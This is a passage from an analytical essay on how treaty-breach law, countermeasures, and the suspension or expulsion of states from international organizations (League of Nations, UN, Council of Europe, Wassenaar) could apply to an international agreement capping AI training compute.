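A party that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty because of a breach must follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 68. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects, it can carry out the measure by sending the others a formal instrument, normally signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. A speech or a post on social media is not enough. The International Law Commission had noticed that leaders sometimes denounce treaties in public statements at moments of tension, and it wanted a more deliberate act.

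In the example, E could use its 10,000 chips to complete three runs of 10^25 FLOP in the three months before A was free to respond. A would surely plead special urgency, and a training run in progress seems as good a case for it as any. But the Convention does not define the phrase or specify who decides whether it applies.

E can also object, and has good reason to. The parties must then look for a solution by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within 12 months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation under Article 66. The conciliators then have 12 months to report, and their report is not binding. China and Russia have not accepted this conciliation procedure.

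What A may do in the meantime is uncertain. Several members of the Commission wanted to send such disputes to the International Court of Justice automatically, but others thought governments would never agree. The commentary says that, if the parties reach deadlock, each government, including A's, must judge the situation for itself and "act as good faith demands".

Under Article 45, a party that knows of a breach but continues to treat the treaty as fully in force may lose the right to rely on that breach. A government that wants to wait before responding should therefore state early, in writing, that it reserves its position.

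Article 68, which lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, suits an AI agreement quite well. Some governments disliked this rule because other parties use the notice period to prepare for the change and want to know whether it is coming. The Commission thought it more important to encourage states to change their minds. A could give notice, tell E exactly what would lead A to revoke it, and keep the treaty if E complied.

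An agreement could change any part of this procedure. It could, for example, set a waiting period of days, name the body that declares an emergency, and send disputes to technically qualified judges.

### Countermeasures

A state that wants to respond faster can use a *countermeasure*, a normally unlawful act that a state may take, within limits, to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. Countermeasures fall under the law of state responsibility, which covers the consequences of wrongful acts in general, rather than the law of treaties.

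Suspending part of a treaty under Article 60 can look the same from outside as taking a countermeasure. If A stops delivering chips that it owes to E, it could be doing either. Suspension under Article 60 would suspend A's duty to deliver, whereas a countermeasure would leave the duty in place and excuse A from performing it as long as E is in breach and the response stays within the limits on countermeasures. That excuse ends when E complies, and A must then resume deliveries.

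Countermeasures have advantages for a state in A's position. The breach does not have to be material, and A may withhold performance under a different treaty, such as a trade or aviation agreement with E. A must call on E to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, but it does not have to wait three months and can take urgent steps at once to protect its rights.

Most important, A can respond without D's agreement. Every party to a training cap would probably count as injured by E's training run, because the law of state responsibility treats a breach that radically changes every party's position as an injury to each of them. A, B and C could each withhold benefits from E and keep observing the cap among themselves. This would isolate E without dissolving the treaty, a result that Article 60 allows only if D agrees. If A has no legal duty to supply E with chips, it can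 stop selling them without any justification.

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible. It may not involve the use or threat of force, or violate basic human rights. A military strike on a data centre, which the MIRI draft would allow in the extreme case, therefore needs some other legal basis. State A may direct a countermeasure only at the state that committed the breach. Training above the cap would not qualify, because it would violate A's duties to B, C and D, which have done nothing wrong.

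A also acts at its own risk. If the logs were forged or the run was below the cap, A would have had no excuse for stopping its deliveries and would itself be the state in breach.

### Four cases before the International Court of Justice

Governments have argued about these rules in court several times. In the four best-known cases, judges upheld a termination for breach only once, in the Namibia opinion.

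After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, for the benefit of the territory's people. South Africa imposed its racial policies there and refused international supervision. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated. South Africa replied that nothing in the mandate allowed anyone to revoke it, and that the League's rule of unanimity would have required South Africa's own consent anyway.

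The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1971. The judges wrote that a right to terminate for breach must be presumed to exist in all treaties, except for humanitarian provisions, so a treaty's silence does not exclude it. On unanimity, they wrote that "the consent of the wrongdoer to such a form of termination cannot be required".

If the accused has a veto on the Council, a lawyer for the other member could use that sentence to argue that a general rule of consensus does not let a state veto the response to its own breach. But the analogy is imperfect. A mandate was a kind of trust, supervised by the UN as the League's successor, and the judges were interpreting old texts that said nothing about revocation. Two superpowers that had deliberately negotiated a veto for themselves would have a stronger claim that they meant it to apply. The opinion also had little immediate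 effect. The judges noted that calling a situation illegal does not end it, and the General Assembly had no means of making South Africa leave Namibia, which became independent in 1990.

The ICAO case concerned which body could hear such a dispute. In early 1971, hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and destroyed it. India blamed Pakistan and banned Pakistani civil aircraft from its airspace, which forced flights between the two halves of Pakistan into a long detour. Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council. India answered that Pakistan's conduct was a material breach, that the aviation treaties were therefore suspended between the two countries, and that the Council had no power to apply treaties that were not in operation.

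The International Court of Justice held, by 14 votes to 2, that the Council could hear the complaint. A state cannot avoid a treaty's dispute-settlement clause by declaring the treaty suspended, because one purpose of such a clause may be to test whether the suspension is valid. Otherwise any government could escape judgment just by announcing a suspension. The judges did not decide whether India had been entitled to close its airspace.

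In an AI agreement, this ruling would help both sides, because E could not avoid a tribunal by announcing that it had suspended the treaty, and the tribunal could also examine A's own suspension. But the ruling helps only if the negotiators have given some body the power to decide disputes.

The Danube dams case shows how an injured state can get the timing wrong. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams together at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, partly over environmental fears. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it would terminate the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river that October.

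In *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice found both states in breach. It ruled by 14 votes to 1 that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon its works. Hungary's termination of the treaty also failed, because it gave notice in May and the other side's material breach came only with the diversion in October. Hungary's own earlier breach counted against it, and the Court disapproved of its giving only six days' notice. The Court regarded the procedural articles of the Vienna Convention as broadly reflecting customary law, at least in requiring states to act in good faith. This matters for a country such as the United States, which never ratified the Convention.

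The judges also ruled against Czechoslovakia. They found that the diversion was not a justified countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river, which was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. They held that the treaty was still in force, although neither state had complied with it, and told the two governments to negotiate.

In the five-party example, inspectors might notice that E had bought ten times the chips it needed and was building a vast data centre. Construction alone would probably not breach a cap on training, just as the building work in Czechoslovakia was not yet the relevant breach. A would have to wait until E exceeded the cap to invoke a breach, and by then the training run might be a few days from completion. An agreement could address this by prohibiting the preparations themselves, for example by limiting undeclared clusters.

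The last of the four cases was about whether alleged breaches were proven or only a pretext. Greece objected for years to its northern neighbour's use of the name Macedonia. In an Interim Accord of 1995, it promised not to block the country from joining international organizations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". When the country sought to join NATO in 2008, Greece objected anyway. The International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) lists three defences that Greece based on alleged breaches by its neighbour: that it did not have to perform its obligations while the other side was failing to perform its own, that it was responding to a material breach, and that its objection was a countermeasure.

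All three of Greece's arguments failed. The judges found only one breach by the neighbour, an army unit's use of a symbol that the Accord prohibited. The breach was not material, and it had ended in 2004, four years before the NATO summit, so Greece could hardly have been trying to stop it. The judges found by 15 votes to 1 that Greece had broken its promise, as International Law Observer reported. They granted no other remedy, and the neighbour joined NATO only in 2020, after agreeing to call itself North Macedonia.

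The judges left open whether a state may ever withhold performance just because the other side is not performing. Simma (2011), in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*, thought they should have answered with an unqualified "no", because Article 60 had left no room for such a defence. His position is attractive for an agreement with many technical duties, since some party will always be late with a report or in dispute about a cluster. If each lapse excused another party's lapse, with no test of seriousness and no notice, the parties could gradually stop performing the treaty without anyone having decided to end it.

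### Two nuclear treaties without a judge

None of these cases involved a treaty limiting the arms of great powers. The United States and Russia have relied on the same rules against each other twice in recent years, and no court or council decided who was right in either case.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed, among other things, that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Four years of talks did not resolve the dispute. On December 4, 2018, the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance.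 NATO's foreign ministers supported the finding.

Russia did not change course. On February 1, 2019, the United States announced that it would suspend the treaty the next day and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the exit clause. Russia announced its own suspension on February 2. The treaty ended on August 2, and about two weeks later the United States tested a type of ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had prohibited.

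The American legal case was fairly strong if the facts were as Washington described them. Some other former Soviet republics were also parties on paper, but in practice the dispute was between two parties, so the simple bilateral rule applied. Sixty days is less than three months, but Russia had had years of warning. The United States hardly needed to argue breach, since the exit clause let it leave on six months' notice anyway. It also had another motive for leaving. When President Trump first announced in October 2018 that he meant to leave, he complained about China, which had never been a party and was free to build such missiles. A state can easily have both a real violation to point to and other reasons to leave, which makes the Commission's distinction between breach and pretext hard to apply.

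The remedy did not bring Russia back into compliance. It released both the United States and Russia from the ban, and Russia no longer had to deny having the missile to preserve the treaty. For a state that feared falling behind, this may still have been better than observing the ban while Russia did not. Suspending a training cap under the same rule would also release the defector from the cap.

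New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine had led to Western sanctions, Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying. On February 21, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia cited American hostility and an old complaint about how the United States had converted some of its bombers and submarine launchers, but said it would continue to observe the numerical limits.

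The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, so Russia had to find a ground in general international law, and the United States denied that its own conduct had provided one. In the American view, Russia was still bound by every provision and was violating several.

The United States responded to Russia's refusal of inspections under New START with countermeasures, although it could have called the refusal a material breach and suspended the treaty. During 2023 it stopped giving Russia its regular data on American nuclear forces and most notifications about the movement of missiles and launchers, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said that it would reverse these steps if Russia complied, and it kept to the warhead limit. The treaty stayed in force for both countries,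 at least in the American view, and neither announced that it would build beyond the limits.

Countermeasures thus preserved more of New START than suspension did of the INF Treaty. But they did not restore inspections, without which the United States could no longer certify how many warheads Russia had deployed. The legal dispute was still unresolved when New START expired on February 5, 2026.

The comparison between the two treaties only partly applies to AI. Russia had its own reasons to stay near the limit, since warheads are slow and expensive to build and deploy, and American satellites could still watch its missile silos and submarine bases. A government that stopped AI inspections could exceed a cap within weeks, inside a building that looked the same from above. The other parties could respond with countermeasures and keep the cap among themselves, as the United States kept to its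 warhead limit, but they would have much less time to find out whether keeping it was still safe.

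## Expelling a great power: the Soviet Union in 1939 and Russia in 2022

The INF Treaty and New START had no membership to revoke, so the United States and Russia could respond to a breach only by not carrying out their own obligations. In an international organization, the other members may also be able to take away a state's votes, seats and services. Organizations have seldom done this to a great power. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. Within four months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, at least thirteen organizations had reduced or ended Russia's participation, according to a list in Buscemi's *Outcasting the Aggressor* (2022).

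### The League's only expulsion

The League, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, took most decisions by unanimity. Article 16 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) made an exception for expulsion. The Council, the League's executive body, could expel a state that had violated the Covenant if "all the other Members" on the Council agreed, so the accused state had no vote. *With or Without You* (Steininger, 2021) cites the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who explained in 1935 that the clause protected against a covenant-breaker that tried to block all League business by voting against every proposal.

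On November 30, 1939, the Soviet Union, which had a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council, invaded Finland. When Finland appealed to the League, the Soviet government replied that there was no war, since it had signed a friendship treaty with a puppet Finnish government it had set up. Argentina then told the League's Assembly, in which all members sat, that it would not consider itself a member as long as the Soviet Union was one.

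On December 14, 1939, the Assembly condemned the invasion. According to Time's *The League* (1939), the Assembly's president, Carl Hambro of Norway, asked everyone in favour to remain seated, and the result was unanimous because nobody stood up. A League of Nations Council resolution of the same day found that the Soviet Union had, by its own act, "placed itself outside the League of Nations" and was therefore no longer a member.

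Only seven of the Council's fifteen members voted to expel the Soviet Union: Britain, France, Belgium, Bolivia, Egypt, South Africa and the Dominican Republic. Four abstained and the rest were absent. According to Time, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained because they felt uncomfortably close to the Soviet Union, China because it needed Soviet supplies for its war against Japan, and Finland because it did not want to be both plaintiff and judge. The Council's president ruled that abstentions did not count against unanimity. Moscow News' *Appraisal by Authoritative Soviet Circles Of Dec. 14 Resolution* (1939) pointed out that Bolivia, Egypt and South Africa had received their seats on the eve of the vote.

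The Soviet complaint was self-serving, but there was real legal doubt about the expulsion. *Was the Soviet Union Expelled From the League of Nations?* (Gross, 1945) collects the opinions of earlier commentators on the Covenant, several of whom had written that every Council member except the accused had to be present and vote for expulsion. On that reading, the Soviet Union's expulsion was invalid.

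The expulsion did little for Finland. Francis Cremins, the Irish delegate in Geneva, wrote that the Finns had been less concerned with expelling the Soviet Union than with getting help (*Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe*, 1939). The Assembly had asked members to send what they could, but Belgium and the Netherlands declared that the request implied no collective action, and the Scandinavian states abstained on anything connected with sanctions. France offered some old artillery and Britain a few more aircraft. Finland fought on until March 1940, then made peace and gave up about a tenth of its territory.

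The League also gained little from expelling the Soviet Union. Japan, Germany and Italy had already left, and the League played almost no further part in the war before its members dissolved it in 1946. The expulsion looked selective, because the League had never expelled Japan for seizing Manchuria or Italy for conquering Ethiopia, and it came too late to deter anyone. The League's defenders could still say that it had at last upheld its own rules.

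The Soviet government announced that the Covenant no longer bound it and that it would "henceforth have its hands free". A member that wanted to withdraw had to give two years' notice and fulfil its obligations first, but expulsion ended the Soviet Union's membership within a day. Jenks had argued that some duties might survive expulsion, but no one could enforce them.

The League's clause shows that an agreement can allow the expulsion of a founder or other leading power if the accused has no vote. The same clause would work badly in the MIRI draft's two-member Council, because "all the other members" would be one state, and the United States or China could expel its main rival unilaterally. A larger council would avoid this, but many of its members would depend on American or Chinese chips, as China depended on Soviet supplies in 1939, and might prefer to abstain. Drafters should therefore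 specify whether an abstention or absence counts against the required majority.

### The veto in the UN Charter

The states that founded the United Nations in San Francisco in 1945 disagreed about whether to have an expulsion clause. Papers Past's *Power of Expulsion* (1945), a newspaper report from that May, says the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union pressed for one. Smaller states answered that suspension was punishment enough and that the new organization should include everyone. A committee voted 19 to 10 in favour of an expulsion power, one vote short of the required two-thirds majority.

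The great powers had the question of expulsion reopened. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), Senator Tom Connally advised conceding the point, since the United States was "secure because it had a veto" over expulsion proceedings. He added that the smaller nations, which had no veto, were wary of the clause. The UN Charter still included it.

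Under Article 5 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may suspend the rights of a member against which the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action. Under Article 6, it may expel a member that has persistently violated the Charter's principles. Both require a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto. A permanent member can also prevent its own suspension by vetoing the preventive or enforcement action that must come first. The League of Nations, by contrast, did not count the accused state's vote on its own expulsion.

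The Soviet Union's expulsion in 1939 was part of the argument for this change. Gross quotes a Soviet periodical that defended the great-power veto in 1944 by recalling that the League had expelled the Soviet Union but not Italy, which had invaded Ethiopia.

As of December 2026, the UN has never used either article. The most serious attempt was against South Africa, over apartheid and its refusal to leave Namibia. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Adding to the record a failed 1974 proposal to expel South Africa* that thirty-eight countries spoke for expulsion and ten of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it. France, Britain and the United States vetoed it. South Africa was not a permanent member, so the veto can also protect a permanent member's friends.

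The General Assembly excluded South Africa's delegates without the Security Council's approval. In September 1974, a month before the vetoes, it had rejected their credentials, the documents that show who represents a state. In November the Assembly's president ruled that they therefore could not take part. South Africa remained a UN member but stayed out of the Assembly until 1994. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Assembly exceeded its powers. In 1992 the Assembly also barred the delegation of what remained of Yugoslavia, this time on the Security Council's recommendation. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a reference work by Sievers and Daws, describes that decision as less than a full suspension and a poor precedent, because the legal confusion over Yugoslavia's status lasted for years.

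These workarounds have not succeeded against Russia. Anwarul Chowdhury, a former UN ambassador of Bangladesh, told the news agency IPS that Russia could veto any recommendation to exclude it. Some lawyers reply that the Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but that rule covers only certain decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Ukrainian diplomats are still looking for a way to exclude Russia. In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported on their plan to have the General Assembly examine whether Russia ever properly inherited the Soviet Union's seat.

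An AI agreement modelled on the Charter would have an expulsion clause that could remove a small state without powerful friends but never a founder. This would be unfair, and smaller parties would see that as clearly as they did in 1945, but the unfairness may be worth accepting. The United States never joined the League and three great powers left it, while all five permanent members have stayed in the UN. If an AI agreement depends mainly on keeping Washington and Beijing under the same cap, a clause that threatens neither of them may help it survive. The clause would not deter them, so the agreement would need another deterrent.

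### Russia and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, had 47 members in early 2022, and none had a veto. Article 8 of its Statute lets the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, suspend a member that seriously violates the rule of law or human rights and ask it to withdraw. If the member refuses, the Committee may end its membership. According to Steininger, the required majority is two thirds.

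The Committee did not use Article 8 when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The organization's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, instead used its control over credentials to take away the Russian delegation's rights to vote, sit on the Assembly's leading bodies and take part in observing elections. It extended these measures in 2015, and Russia stopped sending a delegation in 2016.

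In 2017 Russia, one of the five largest contributors, also stopped paying, which caused a budget crisis. In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers brokered a compromise, and a month later the Assembly changed its rules so that it could no longer suspend a delegation's rights to vote, speak and be represented. Russia, which still held Crimea, returned with full rights over the objections of Ukrainian and Georgian delegates.

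Supporters of the compromise wanted to keep Russia talking and to preserve Russians' access to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against member states. They also had a legal argument, because the organization's own lawyers had concluded that the Assembly could not remove membership rights as fully as it had. Critics called the compromise appeasement. The suspension had plainly failed to change Russia's conduct, and Russia had got the organization to alter its rules.

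A founder of an AI agreement could do the same if it paid for a large share of the inspectors or supplied the chips for the common programme. Drafters could reduce that pressure by keeping a reserve large enough to run inspections for several years without the biggest contributor. They should also specify what a suspended state must do to regain its rights, so that those rights are not restored just to end a budget crisis.

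After the dispute over Crimea, the Council of Europe created a joint procedure for serious violations. It provides for a mission to the state concerned, a list of reforms and about a year in all before a decision on expulsion. The Council acted much faster after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia on February 25, 2022, the day after the invasion began. Russia gave notice on March 15 that it would withdraw, and the Committee expelled it the next day, with immediate effect.

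Russia's notice would have taken effect only at the end of 2022. Buscemi observes that it was unclear whether the organization regarded the notice as valid. A government that withdraws first can tell its own public that it left by choice. Greece's military government did this successfully in December 1969, announcing its withdrawal at the meeting that was due to vote on its expulsion. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

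Expulsion also ended Russia's participation in the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies, but the court decided that Russia remained bound for six months, until September 16, 2022. The court can still judge acts committed before that date, but not later ones. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014. Russia no longer takes part in the proceedings, and a Russian law of June 2022 forbids carrying out judgments that became final after March 15 of that year.

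The main objection to expelling a state from a human rights system, which Steininger set out before the invasion, is that it penalizes the people the system exists to protect. More than 140 million people in Russia lost the right to bring new complaints. That right had practical value because Russia often paid the compensation the court awarded, even when it ignored the court's demands to change its laws. Buscemi adds that a suspended member remains in the organization and open to its pressure.

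The argument for expulsion is that an organization founded on human rights loses credibility if a member can wage a war of conquest and keep its seat. Steininger also doubted that deference worked on governments that were attacking the system. Russia's Constitutional Court had claimed since 2015 that Russia could disregard some of the Strasbourg court's judgments, and years of patience had not changed that position.

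The case for exclusion is stronger for 2022 than it would have been in 2014, because by March 2022 Russia was leaving anyway. If the Committee had accepted Russia's notice of withdrawal, the court's jurisdiction would probably have lasted until the end of December instead of mid-September. The expulsion itself therefore took away about three and a half months of Russians' legal protection, and most of the loss came from their own government's decision to leave.

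The same interval could matter more under a training cap. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 chips would perform nearly 4 × 10^25 operations in three and a half months, almost forty times the MIRI limit. Keeping a departing founder bound for as long as possible would be worthwhile, if only so that the other members could call its training unlawful. But Russia's refusal to cooperate suggests that inspectors should expect to lose access long before the founder's duties expire. A clause that preserved jurisdiction over past acts would let a tribunal rule on the training run that caused the dispute, but it would not prevent further runs.

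### A vote in the General Assembly

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 member states, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms. The 2006 resolution that created the Council allows the Assembly to suspend a member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. Suspension requires two thirds of the members present and voting, and no state has a veto. Libya was the first member suspended, in March 2011, when the Assembly acted without a vote after Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters. The Assembly restored Libya's rights that November, after a new government had replaced Gaddafi's.

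On April 7, 2022, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the majority was 79%, but the 93 states were fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. A month earlier, 141 states had voted to condemn the invasion. Buscemi notes that governments that had agreed to condemn Russia disagreed about whether to suspend it. China, which would be one of the two leading members under the MIRI plan, voted against the suspension.

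Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Human Rights Council. It stood for election again in October 2023 and lost. Leaving gave it no legal advantage, because a state's human rights duties do not depend on having a seat. The Council reviews the record of every UN member, and in October 2022 it created a post for an independent expert to report on the situation inside Russia.

This is the most useful of the UN's arrangements for an AI agreement. If the main treaty contains the cap and the inspections, and a separate elected body handles something else of value, the parties can remove a founder from that body without releasing it from the cap. A founder that resigns its seat in protest is still bound too. Getting the founders to agree to this would be difficult. The United States and China might accept a vote without a veto for a body that sets technical standards or shares out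 chips for research, but they would be much less likely to accept one for a body that could authorize sanctions.

### Export controls under a consensus rule

Some organizations suspended Russia in 2022 although their rules did not clearly allow it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine science, may suspend a member for unpaid dues, but its members suspended Russia over the war by 18 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty behind the Danube Commission, which oversees navigation on the river, has no suspension clause, but the commission's members voted 9 to 1 to bar Russian representatives from meetings.

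Buscemi finds the legal basis for such decisions doubtful, since an organization has only the powers its members have given it, and a power to punish is hard to infer when its rules don't mention one. She also thinks courts are unlikely to rule on the question, because the political bodies control the process and a suspended member usually has nowhere to appeal. In practice, then, a large enough majority could remove a member without an explicit clause, as long as it could hold a vote and win it. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had no means of outvoting Russia.

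The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and coordinates export controls on weapons and on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include advanced chips and the machines that make them. Russia and the United States were founding participants. There are now 42 participants, and China is not among them. They agree on common lists of goods to control, which they normally update every December, and tell one another about some of the exports they have refused. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides on its own export licences. The participants make all joint decisions by consensus, and there is no procedure for suspending or expelling a participant.

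Russia kept its place after the invasion because any proposal to remove it would have needed Russia's agreement. Every addition to the lists needed its agreement too. The participants continued to make small changes, but proposals to control newer technologies, including quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, failed. Western officials blamed Russia for blocking them.

The other participants worked around it in two ways. First, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and others used their own laws to restrict exports of chips and many other goods to Russia, beginning on the day of the invasion. Nearly forty governments eventually joined in. Russia could not prevent this, because the Wassenaar Arrangement had never given it a right to receive anything.

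Governments had to improvise more with the newer technologies. From 2023, Spain, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and several other countries introduced very similar national controls on the items that had stalled. In September 2024 the United States adopted its own version and waived many of its licence requirements for exports to countries with matching controls, which gave other governments a reason to follow. In 2025 the European Union added many of the same items to its common list.

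This coordination preserved much of what the participants wanted from the arrangement, but it leaves gaps, because some countries find it legally or politically difficult to control goods that are not on an agreed international list. Companies also have to follow national rules that differ in detail, and governments have reason to share less in the official meetings while Russia attends them.

Encouragingly for an agreement on chips, suppliers can penalize a member without suspending or expelling it, as long as each government can carry out its part of the penalty alone. A consensus rule does far more damage to the parties' ability to change the agreement than to their ability to penalize a member. A cap on training has to come down as algorithms improve, and the list of controlled chips has to grow as designers find ways around it. A defector with a veto could block both changes, leaving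 the agreement unable to limit anyone. Drafters could address this by making the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless the parties vote to stop it, or by letting a technical body update the lists without a founder's consent.

The workaround also depended on which country had defected. Russia makes few advanced chips, and nearly all the states that control the supply opposed it. If the United States were the defector, the remaining parties would have to withhold chips and machines from the country that designs most of the world's AI chips, and several of those parties rely on it for their defence.

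## How often members are suspended, and what follows

Unlike Russia and the Soviet Union, most suspended members are smaller states that lost their seats after a coup or a stolen election. The fullest record of these cases is in *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025). Governments have also been suspended for attacking protesters, as when the Arab League suspended Libya and Syria in 2011, although most of the League's governments were autocratic and might have done the same.

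### What the count includes

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data cover 534 organizations and 198 states from 1914 to 2022. To qualify, an organization needs at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat. As they explain in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, these criteria exclude informal groups such as the G7, treaties without a headquarters such as New START, and bodies without an independent secretariat such as the UN Human Rights Council. The General Assembly's April 2022 vote to suspend Russia from the Council is therefore not in the data. An AI treaty between only the United States and China would not qualify either.

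International organizations do not report membership changes to any common register, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched a large database of news reports, then filled gaps from archives and other sources. This method should catch any departure that made the news, but it may miss quiet ones from small technical bodies.

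The study found 488 exits, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions. The suspensions run from 1939 to 2022, slightly more than one a year. They include expulsions, because only a handful of those proved permanent and governments use "suspension" and "expulsion" interchangeably. This grouping makes sense for research on coups but is less helpful to someone drafting a cap on AI training, who needs to know whether a state's duties continued after it lost its rights.

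Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities, or large losses of democracy or human rights, which political scientists call backsliding. The other cases, about thirty in more than eighty years, cover every other kind of violation, including wars of aggression. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, as organizations paid more attention to democracy. They peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022, when the data end.

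### Which violators keep their seats

The low total does not mean that violations are rare. Donno (2010) observed in *Who Is Punished?* that regional organizations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in regions where most governments are democratic.

To explain this variation, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled data on suspensions and on the democratic commitments in organizations' charters from 1980 to 2010 for their article *Credible Commitments?* (2019). They then tested statistically how states that were suspended for breaking such commitments differed from those that broke them and were not. Suspension was less likely for states with large oil reserves and in organizations where voting rules and large memberships gave more governments a chance to block it. In their later summary for Good Authority, they add that allies of regional powers and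 states with larger economies are also less likely to be suspended, and that organizations with more democratic members are more likely to suspend states for democratic backsliding.

Two decisions by the African Union in 2021 illustrate the pattern. In April, after rebels killed Chad's president, a group of officers set aside the constitution and installed his son. The African Union did not suspend Chad, which exports oil and had one of the strongest armies fighting jihadists in the region. A few weeks later, it suspended Mali, which exports no oil, after a coup. Defenders of the Chad decision could point to the president's sudden death and the rebels' advance, but Chad's usefulness to its neighbours surely helped it avoid suspension.

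Decision rules can also affect how often members are suspended. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) compares the rules of five regional organizations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from the Union's activities. Under ASEAN's charter, the members' leaders decide by consensus how to respond to a serious breach. When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, ASEAN kept the country as a member and only stopped inviting its ruling general to summits.

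These are correlations in historical data, and states with oil also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as which foreign armies they host. But if the pattern holds for AI agreements, the countries most able to exceed a training cap are the least likely to lose their membership for it. The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and many of the states that would vote on their suspension are their allies or depend on them for trade.

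### Returning without reforming

Almost 80% of suspended states later return to the same organization, compared with half of those that withdraw. Most suspension decisions list conditions for return, but Good Authority notes that organizations sometimes readmit states that have not fully met them, so the return rate is not a success rate.

In June 2009 the Honduran army flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country, and the Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week. The government that replaced Zelaya refused to reinstate him and stayed in power until an election that November produced a successor. Honduras regained its seat in 2011, after Zelaya was allowed to return home but not to office. The Arab League gave Libya's seat to the rebels in August 2011 because they were winning the war. It readmitted Syria in May 2023 although Bashar al-Assad, whose crackdown had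 caused the suspension, was still president.

Suspension does harm the suspended member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard membership as a public promise, so outsiders take its loss as a sign that a government does not keep its promises. They report that after an exit, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade a country, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Investors also lose confidence, and a worse risk rating can raise the interest a government pays on its debt. However, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found only limited material losses from voluntary withdrawals.

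It is hard to tell how much of this damage suspension causes. Coups also frighten investors, so a risk rating that falls after a suspension might have fallen because of the coup alone. Comparing suspended states with states that had similar coups but kept their seats may not settle the question, because the latter tend to be richer and better connected, and their ratings might have held up even if they had been suspended.

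Researchers often deal with this kind of problem in two stages. They first estimate each violator's chance of suspension from its wealth, oil and alliances and from the organization's rules, then compare what happened to suspended and unsuspended states, adjusting for that chance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's book follows the same order, with one chapter on the predictors of suspension and the next on its consequences.

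A two-stage estimate is most convincing when it uses something that affects the chance of suspension but has no other influence on the outcome. An organization's voting rule might qualify, because investors presumably don't care whether a suspension needs two thirds of the votes or all of them, although organizations with strict voting rules may also have different kinds of members. The adjustment cannot remove the effect of unmeasured factors. If an especially brutal coup both provokes a suspension and drives investors away, the suspension will seem more harmful than it was. With only 101 cases, spread over many decades and several kinds of violation, a modest effect could easily be missed.

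The evidence that suspension changes how a country is governed is weaker. Good Authority reports that exits sometimes lead to changes in states and organizations, but that exit alone rarely leads to deep changes. This is unsurprising because most organizations have no troops and cannot remove a government that is willing to accept the consequences of staying in power.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas nevertheless think that the prospect of exclusion restrains governments, and they call exit a "diffuse enforcement mechanism". They may be right. If a general decides against a coup because the country would lose aid and standing, there is no suspension to record. The dataset includes only cases in which deterrence had already failed, so it probably makes the threat look weaker than it is.

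### ECOWAS and the three Sahel states

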